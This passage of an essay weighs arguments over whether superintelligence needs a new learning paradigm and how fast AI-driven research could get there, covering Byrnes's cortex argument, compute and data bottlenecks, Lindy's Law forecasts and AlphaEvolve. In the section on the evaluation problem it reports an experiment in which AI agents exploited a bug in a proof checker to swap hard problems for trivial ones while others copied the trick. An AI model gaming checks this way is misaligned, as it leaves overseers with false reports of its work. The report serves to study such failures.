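Byrnes has a better argument, based on the human brain. The brain's folded outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak, move and reason. Evolution shaped the brain for life on the African savannah, yet people with the same brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets. So at least one algorithm can do these things, and nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about the six layers. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program with the abilities of a human brain, and existing simulations fall far short of that.

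He argues that the algorithm must also be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which amounts to two bits, so the genome holds at most

3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

and only part of that concerns the brain. Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.

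A short recipe can still be hard to find. One reader of the essay pointed out that the genome has plenty of room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each of which might take researchers a long time to discover. Evolution also works through small changes that are useful in themselves, which suggests that the brain acquired its innovations one by one. Another reader replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may find that it does nothing until the last part is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could likewise find that nothing works until they have every part.

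Some critics think that people have already found much of the algorithm. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another reader, who had built models of the basal ganglia, which lie deeper in the brain, thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same kind of thing, because both build a large predictive model of the world. This reader thought language models are more likely to lack something like the deeper structures. On this view, AGI would be a language model with additions and would not need a new paradigm.

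Byrnes thinks AI researchers don't understand the cortex, but already know about the brain's other tricks, such as learning from the gap between expected and actual reward, and use them where they help. He says the cortex's circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Brains also keep learning throughout life, plan with a model of the world, and don't do the kind of imitation learning that language models depend on.

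Rival network designs offer some evidence against him. Several, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as the transformer, but none is much better. One commenter inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, in which case searching for a better design may bring little. Another replied that the bottleneck could come from the overall approach. All these designs are neural networks trained in much the same way, mainly to predict text. Their similar results give reason to doubt that a new network design alone would change much, but they can't show how well a different way of learning would work.

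### Why has nobody found it?

Byrnes thinks such a valuable algorithm could exist without any company having found it yet, though he concedes that technologies with huge profit potential seldom appear many years after they become possible. The exceptions he gives include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize, whose proof might turn out to be elegant. Researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

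The suitcase is a poor precedent, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to invent a better one. The other examples are closer precedents. Byrnes relies most on the cortex, which people have studied for decades without working out what it does.

One of Byrnes's readers drew the opposite lesson from those decades, doubting that anyone would find the core algorithm in the next five or ten years when neuroscientists still hadn't. Another replied that experiments on the right scale have only recently become cheap. A human lifetime of thought might correspond to 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Even so, this second reader gave AGI only about a 20 per cent chance within ten years if progress with current methods stalled. Byrnes tentatively guessed in 2025 that the new paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to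 25 years.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU or so would be enough both to train an AI with human ability and to run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22, or roughly a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took. Training might take many months on a single gaming GPU, but he thinks researchers would more likely use ten or so data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

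The guess rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. Many people would support it by pointing to how little experience humans need to learn. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles.

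*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) criticises these comparisons in detail and attributes much of the gap to what people know before they start. It describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise the objects in it. People then took more than twenty minutes to finish, up from under two. A reinforcement-learning program, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, did about as well without most of these visual clues, because it had never relied on them. The teenager likewise starts driving lessons after nearly two decades of learning about objects, roads and other people.

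The brain's size may also explain part of the gap. It has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), roughly 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. People probably also rehearse possible actions in their heads, which reduces the real experience they need but takes extra computation. If these explanations are right, matching human learning will usually take more computing than today's leading systems use. The essay estimates that training an AGI would require at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer GPU.

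Byrnes replied in the comments that the efficiency of human learning was not his main reason for the estimate, though he still thinks brains learn more from the same data. He reckons that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory input, yet people blind from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else, so he concludes that the amount of sensory data can't be what makes humans capable. He also proposed a fairer version of the driving test, in which a known general-purpose learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years learning from virtual worlds, videos and books, and then get 30 hours in a car. He is sure that no current algorithm could learn to drive this way, because companies would have used this method if it worked, as it would have been far easier than what they actually did.

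The essay's author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing program, with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and the program would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. The claim that a gaming GPU would be enough for a human-like learning algorithm remains a guess based on contested neuroscience. The argument from the cortex doesn't depend on that guess, because an algorithm could learn as people do and still need a data centre.

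### Thirty person-years

Byrnes also thinks that once a new paradigm stops looking irrelevant to AGI, it will take very little further research to reach superintelligence. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions that he says *AI 2027* envisions for the same gap. His estimate leaves out the work of discovering the algorithm and getting it to do anything impressive. It counts only research done after the new systems are clearly relevant to AGI, for example because they help with AI research or open up large new markets. Language models passed that point long ago. He thinks a new paradigm will get little attention until it can do things that language models can't, and that most of the work will be over by then.

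He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. A brain-like system would also have to learn from scratch, but nothing would keep it at human level. Engineers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies and merge what they had learned. If the engineers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would be much more useful once someone understood the overall design.

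Greenblatt replied in the comments that a simple core doesn't mean quick development. He wrote that the core of modern language models could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet those models took many years of research. He expects developers to start with a crude version of any new paradigm, run on a very large cluster, that might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain. They could make this version useful early by training it partly on human data or combining it with language models. He also reads the history of Go differently. By his estimate, AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play, and programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the human range.

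Byrnes doubts that adding imitation would help. He thinks a person would understand less if a module in her brain made her repeat whatever she heard. He also argues that a combined system no better than a language model would not yet count as relevant, so his estimate of 30 person-years would not include the work of improving it. Excluding that work makes the estimate easier to defend but less informative about how long the whole development will take.

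In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes later looked for evidence in the history of language models. He relied partly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments with individual innovations accounted for only a small part of the efficiency gains that other researchers had estimated. Byrnes concluded that the transformer was a major advance, but that other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 had made training only perhaps ten times more efficient. He attributed much of the remaining progress to better data, longer context and engineering for particular chips.

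If Byrnes is right, researchers get close to the limits of a new method quickly, and a successor to language models wouldn't need thousands of person-years of refinement. He doesn't consider this very strong evidence, and says that he has never trained a language model. The finding is also a problem for Greenblatt's picture of many modest gains that multiply, but only partly, because Eth and Davidson count better data as software progress. Automated researchers could therefore keep improving language models even if the core algorithm had little room for improvement.

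### If a language model makes the discovery

Someone who accepts the two-stage scenario can agree with Byrnes that superintelligence needs a new algorithm, but expect AI systems built with present methods to find it. Byrnes disagrees, and expects language models to help only in the way that tools such as Google and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, have helped. In 2026 he still thought that language models would always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a paradigm, and that humans would do most of it.

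He also isn't sure that it matters who makes the discovery. Even if language models made it almost alone, he sees the period before the shift as a lesser problem, which most alignment researchers are already working on. He wants to prepare for the period afterwards, when he expects AI to be much harder to align.

The comparison with earlier tools was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now. On METR's evidence, AI has sped up progress at Anthropic far more than a programming library normally would. But faster progress with known methods doesn't show that AI can invent a new one, so Byrnes could still be right about who will find the next paradigm even if he underestimated the tools.

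### Other searches for a successor

In 2026 Byrnes listed Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus among the critics who share his doubts about language models, and called them his "strange bedfellows". They have similar doubts for different reasons. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws on the history of AI. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that use growing computing power outperform methods that build in human knowledge in the long run.

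The blog youngju.dev (2026) interprets Sutton's recent criticism of language models using the two general methods he named, learning and search. On this reading, language models have scaled up learning, but from human text, which is finite and second-hand. They remain weak at search, which here means acting in the world to create new data. That makes them the largest attempt yet to build in human knowledge, though many people read Sutton's essay as an argument for making them bigger. If the blogger's account is right, Sutton and Byrnes both see dependence on human writing as a limit. But Sutton's argument doesn't require copying the cortex, and it has no bearing on whether superintelligence could run on a gaming GPU.

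Other researchers are working on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its surroundings, called a world model, and practises inside it. Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised in its simulation and became the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game during training. EfficientZero V2 beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, although it did badly on some long games where rewards are rare. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* presents both as evidence that known methods can learn from little data. Nobody has yet built a world model that covers close to the range of subjects a language model can handle.

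Byrnes also expects the missing algorithm to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning, but one that nobody has discovered. He and his critic therefore agree on much of what is missing, but disagree about whether researchers can produce it by enlarging and combining existing methods, and about how much computing it will take.

Part of the gap may close without a new paradigm. The same essay describes work by Lee and colleagues, who trained a transformer on patterns from simple grid programs before showing it any language. The model then learned language about one and a half times as fast as one trained from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much ordinary web text. The gain is useful but tiny compared with the gap between a child's 100 million words and a language model's tens of trillions of word fragments.

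Byrnes hopes people looking for a replacement for language models will fail, at least until someone has a much better plan for making that replacement safe.

### What the two-stage scenario can adopt

Someone can believe that language models will reach AGI and still think that superintelligence needs another algorithm. Greenblatt's estimates in his comments on *Foom & Doom 1* are consistent with this view. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2035, he saw about a 65 per cent chance that language models would basically scale to AGI or to the full automation of AI research. He saw perhaps a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would come basically from scaled-up language models, and said he was even more confused about that question.

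The argument from the cortex fits this position well, because automated researchers would have a target they know is possible and a large scientific literature to start from. *AI 2027* uses a version of this idea when it gives Agent-3 expert knowledge of neuroscience.

The estimate of 30 person-years would make the second stage very short once the new algorithm showed promise. Even the inefficient early systems in Eth and Davidson's example match a few thousand experts. If that means 3,000 experts, and the work divides perfectly among them, they would finish 30 person-years of research in

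30 ÷ 3,000 = 0.01 years

or less than four days. A million person-years would take the same workforce more than three centuries. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, and a training run of a couple of weeks would already take longer than the four days. But if Byrnes is even roughly right, finding the algorithm is the slow part, and his 30 person-years don't cover it.

The scenario doesn't depend on a gaming GPU being enough. If training took a thousand times as much computing as Byrnes guesses, it would take about as much as GPT-4 did, which leading companies can now easily afford. His lower figure mainly affects how many other people could build such a system, and therefore whether anyone could regulate it.

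Byrnes also thinks the leap could happen without the feedback from automated research that drives *AI 2027*, since an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be excellent at nearly everything else. If language models do reach AGI, he thinks their most important contribution would be finding the new algorithm. Even a small human team might then be able to finish the work.

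## The case that discovery will be slow

An AI company that switched on a million automated researchers tomorrow would still have only today's chips, tests and training data. Sceptics of a fast second stage think shortages of these would slow the researchers, whether they were making many small improvements or looking for a new learning algorithm.

### Ideas need experiments

Researchers test an idea for training AI by training models with it, which takes chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a larger workforce may mostly produce untested ideas. But good researchers waste fewer experiments, so extra thought can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

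Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, the company will use about 2 per cent more computing per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 0.5 per cent more if σ is 0.5. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one by buying more of the other. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, like buses and bus drivers, and a shortage of one limits output however much the company has of the other.

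Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort, in which K is research computing, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing:

effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table sets γ to one half and keeps computing fixed while the workforce grows.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the workforce | Effort with 10,000 times the workforce |
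|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2.00 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is 0.5, even an infinite workforce could only double research effort. A different γ would move that ceiling but wouldn't remove it.

If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion as long as the returns to research are high enough, which is Eth and Davidson's condition that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that a fixed staff of human researchers could set it off without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

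They then tried to estimate σ by comparing each company's computing per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices. The data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. In a second version, they counted how many near-frontier experiments the computing could run, because a company with larger models presumably needs larger experiments. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

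The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As computing became much cheaper, the companies bought far more of it per employee, as one would expect if it can replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments still became more expensive relative to wages. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing anyway, so they probably couldn't replace experiments with staff.

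Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the version that tries to measure those experiments' effect. The higher estimate is fragile too. When they calculated computing prices differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold under which the inputs are complements.

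Optimists can reply that most experiments can be much smaller than frontier runs. If a team can predict the result of a frontier run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand experiments with the computing it would otherwise spend on one. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But automated researchers might keep improving their predictions, and Greenblatt expects companies to work on this.

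People, like chips, could become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. Better algorithms let a company run more AI labour on the same chips and let AI take over more of the human tasks. If they only increased the amount of AI labour, the company would soon have plenty of it, and the tasks left to a few people would limit its research. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

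### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results still hold for large models. The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that they do. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues think such gains come largely from many incremental changes, and Greenblatt has a similar view. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find out which changes produced the gains.

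Researchers began with a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design it replaced. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold. This counts against Greenblatt's view that improvements seldom interfere with one another.

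Next, they trained both designs at a range of sizes, with up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Removing the transformer improvements made since 2017 hardly affected how performance changed with scale. The team then extrapolated to a typical large training budget of 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
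|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of computing between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

Both of the larger gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this share using logarithms, because the gains multiply. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, they estimate that all the progress might amount to only about a 20-fold gain. Chips following Moore's law would improve by more than that over a decade.

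Growth in computing may have produced much of what looks like algorithmic progress. If researchers discover the transformer once and then train larger models every year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises every year without any new idea. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison they don't improve at all. Eth and Davidson halved their range for r partly because researchers have always had more computing each year, and this result suggests that halving it may not have been enough.

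Greenblatt would train AI systems on small research tasks, where an invention as important as the transformer might look only moderately useful. Another such invention might look worse than existing methods until someone tried it on a much larger model. An AI system trained to improve small models could learn to reject both kinds of invention.

The experiments also suggest a way around this. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models far smaller than GPT-3, by training each design at several sizes and comparing the trends. An AI researcher could do the same with a new idea. The method is less dependable for ideas whose value nobody knows in advance, because a small error in the measured trend grows large when the trend is extrapolated to frontier scale. The team's own multipliers are sensitive to such errors. Their total falls short of the earlier 22,000-fold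 estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small innovations that the team didn't test could explain the gap.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR offer another reply. They accept that past progress favoured large models, but suggest that researchers may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more computing power every year. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but the historical record can't settle it, because computing power grew throughout the period.

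### The evaluation problem

A company also has to know whether each new system is better than the last, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Self-improvement depends on feedback, and as systems become more capable, people need harder and broader tests to tell good changes from bad ones. If the tests don't keep up, progress may stall, or the systems may get better at exploiting flaws in the tests.

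Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The checker counted the hard problems as solved, so a training process that relied on its count would have rewarded the trick.

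Mathematics is one of the easier subjects to check. General intelligence above the human level is much harder to measure, because people can't supply better answers for comparison. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could write the tests, or compete against one another. Developers could also judge systems by their progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but useful feedback would then be slow and rare.

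AI research has one convenient measure, algorithmic efficiency, which automated researchers could keep improving for a long time. But that measure would be much less useful for recognising a new algorithm that improves a system's judgement or strategy.

Discovery may be slow even when AI agents get good feedback. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear score. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed. This is evidence against a rapid explosion from closed, scored tasks alone, though it comes from a single run, and newer models may get further before they level off.

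Genewein and colleagues list six other possible frictions:

- Developers may run out of suitable training data.
- Money, chips or energy may not grow fast enough.
- Neural networks of the present kind may be insufficient for AGI.
- Research may get harder as people use up the easy ideas.
- Systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- Governments or companies may deliberately slow development.

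They offer possible answers to each. For example, keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

The difficulty of forming new concepts matters most for a paradigm shift. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a language model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Even if an AI system proposed new physical concepts, someone would have to test them in experiments, which can't run faster than the chemistry or biology involved. A new learning algorithm is easier to test because the experiment runs on a computer.

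### Human expert data

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted that automated researchers could replace the human experts who teach AI systems their skills. AI companies pay programmers, lawyers and other specialists to write examples and design exercises. He believes it would have been extremely difficult to make GPT-3.5 good at coding in 2022 without such help.

Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. He thinks removing the last two doublings of expert data would have made little difference. He says today's training exercises are better mainly because developers know which ones to build, and AI systems now do much of the building.

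Patel answered that oil makes up only about 1.5 per cent of the economy's output, but the economy would stop without it. He is right that a small share of spending doesn't prove that an input is dispensable. Expert data could complement computing in the same way that experiments may. But Greenblatt claims that companies could manage with less expert data, and the oil comparison doesn't refute that. He suggested comparing a model trained with current methods and very few experts with one trained with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the first to do quite well.

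Patel and Jerry Han studied a related question by training models with old and new methods on old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that their earliest collection, from 2019, contained about 9 billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were collecting text from the whole internet and training separate programs to predict which of it would improve a model. Patel and Han say that a naive interpretation of their result is that most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering, and much less from changes to the models.

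That finding is evidence that data matters, but it gives little support to Patel's objection. Choosing and filtering web pages is research that people can do with code and chips, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. Greenblatt counts it as a kind of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have measured as progress in software. A sceptic can still doubt that gains from better data will continue. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the data for a model's first phase of training may give developers only a one-time gain, although they expect companies to find it easier to expand and automate the data for later phases.

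The objection is stronger for jobs that leave few written records. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether AI will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author looked for strong bottlenecks of this kind and doubted that they would stop progress from accelerating, but accepted that they would slow it down. Such a delay would affect politics and factory work more than AI research, where companies already have the code, the experimental results and the experts.

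### How strong is the feedback today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. In their simplest calculation, it happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

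They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the effect of better algorithms on ability they use 6.5, based on the relationship between training computing and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The effect of better AI on research effort must therefore exceed

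1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15

In other words, a gain of one point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. If they had got no benefit from AI in early 2025, the average gain per point would be

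4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent at every point would have required roughly a ninefold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think even the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress has probably not become self-sustaining, but that the effect of each improvement is growing.

The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes a great deal depending on which one is used, even if everything else stays the same.

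| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source of the estimate | Required research gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for small models | about 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for frontier models | about 18% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, for the first phase of training | about 15% |
| 10-fold | A later estimate by Ho, for all of training | about 7% |

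With the fastest estimate, the reported 9 per cent is already enough to meet the threshold. The first row may be more accurate if a company has no new chips and most algorithmic gains depend on scale. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher.

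Progress can be fast even below the threshold. AI can speed up research a good deal while its progress still depends on companies adding people and chips. Companies are adding both, and revenue from better AI pays for more chips. METR's October evidence from Anthropic is consistent with this. Lifland and colleagues interpreted it as a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress, which is large, but it doesn't show how much further each new model will increase the speed.

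Progress could also come in spurts. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing for a training run, it can at most halve the total computing needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. In that case, efficiency might improve rapidly for a while without a comparable gain in general ability. But they also think that a system built to optimise narrow measures could find by chance an algorithm that learns from far less data and keeps learning after its release. For the two-stage scenario, one such discovery could matter more than the average rate of progress before it.

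### If AGI needs a new paradigm, is it far away?

Some sceptics argue that language models can't become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and its dangers must be far off. Scott Alexander replied in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument and asks how soon one might come.

How long a successor would take to discover depends on how much of the present approach it would replace. LeCun thinks that the first AGI may still use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but won't be a language model. An advance of that size might be comparable to the transformer, which appeared in 2017, nine years before Alexander wrote. A more radical change might be comparable to modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

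To turn these gaps into a forecast, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

t ÷ (a + t)

This follows from assuming that the present is a random moment between the last advance and the next one. The time already past is then equally likely to be any fraction of the whole gap. If the next advance comes within *t* years, that fraction is larger than a ÷ (a + t), and the probability of this is 1 − a ÷ (a + t), which equals t ÷ (a + t). Setting the result to one quarter gives

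4t = a + t, so t = a ÷ 3

The table applies the rule to both of Alexander's examples and to the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967.

| Last comparable advance | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
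| Multi-layer perceptron | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in language models expect AGI. His argument defeats the claim that a new paradigm must be far away, but it gives much weaker support for any particular date. The rule uses a single gap and ignores everything else known about the field, and its result depends on which past advance one chooses for comparison. It also leaves a 25 per cent chance that the next advance as important as the transformer will take more than 27 years. Even that advance might not lead to AGI, especially if AGI needs several such advances.

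Alexander himself expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule predicts. Discoveries may get harder, but the number of AI researchers has grown faster than ever before, and AI systems will increasingly help them. The sceptics' best answer is that the number of chips grew too. If past discoveries needed larger experiments as well as more people, a larger workforce won't speed up the next one as much as Alexander expects.

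He also expects less delay after the discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. Having them partly reduces the concern about methods that work only at scale. A company could now test a promising idea with far more computing power than anyone could have given the transformer in 2017, if it were willing to take chips away from models that already make money.

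Alexander doubts that companies will take that risk while language models keep improving. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion before companies try the alternatives researchers have already proposed and find one that works. This is the most optimistic step in his argument about speed, because it assumes a suitable proposal will exist by then. Byrnes thinks nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

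## Can today's AI systems discover a new paradigm?

AI systems have been improving the methods for building AI since at least 2025, but their discoveries fall into three very different grades. Tuning makes a known method work better, for example through better settings or faster code. A new component, such as a new kind of memory for a network, replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. A new paradigm changes how the system learns.

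Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, name four advances that they consider paradigm shifts. Each joined a new method to a new kind of data:

- AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures
- Large transformers and text from the web
- Training on human feedback and examples of models following instructions
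- Reinforcement learning on chains of thought and collections of problems with checkable answers

On a stricter definition, only the first two would count, because the last two are now ordinary stages of the current recipe. On either definition, an AI system that could change only the network design, with the training data fixed, would have found at most half of each advance. Weston and Foerster add that human researchers reached all four through many smaller results and dead ends, and that the next shifts have not yet been found.

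### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) is the best-known system that uses language models to write better algorithms. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier program from its database, shows it to a Gemini model together with other good programs and their scores, and asks for an edit. It runs, scores and stores the edited program, and the best programs become the starting points for later edits. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of attempts, whereas its predecessor FunSearch could change one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

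Google uses several of the results. One is a short formula for choosing which machine in a data centre should take the next job. It recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be wasted. Another is a rule for a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the rule sets the size of the tiles. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the rule human experts had written, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The work took days of automated experiments, whereas engineers had needed months.

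The difference between 23 per cent and 1 per cent shows how far tuning one part can go. If the kernel now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, its running time has fallen by about 19 per cent, so it can only have taken up about 5 per cent of training time to begin with. Many such gains would add up, but it takes a lot of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. To match one year of that with separate savings of 1 per cent, a company would need *n* of them, where

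0.99^n = 1/3, so n ≈ 109

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is closer to an invention. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4^3 = 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Mathematicians already knew some methods that used fewer than 49, but those don't work recursively, which means that nobody can use them to multiply larger matrices block by block. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six rounds of splitting into blocks give

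(48/49)^6 ≈ 0.88

or about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Nobody had managed this in 56 years. It has nothing to do with learning, however. A network that used the new method would do the same sums in fewer steps.

A year later, Google DeepMind claimed larger gains in its post *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google's chip designers now use the system regularly. In two days it found better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. If the claims are accurate, tuning can bring gains of much more than 1 per cent at a company whose software has had less attention than Google's.

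People still decide what counts as a better solution. AlphaEvolve needs a score that software can calculate, which rules out tasks that require manual experiments. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the scoring program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their own problems before they could guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

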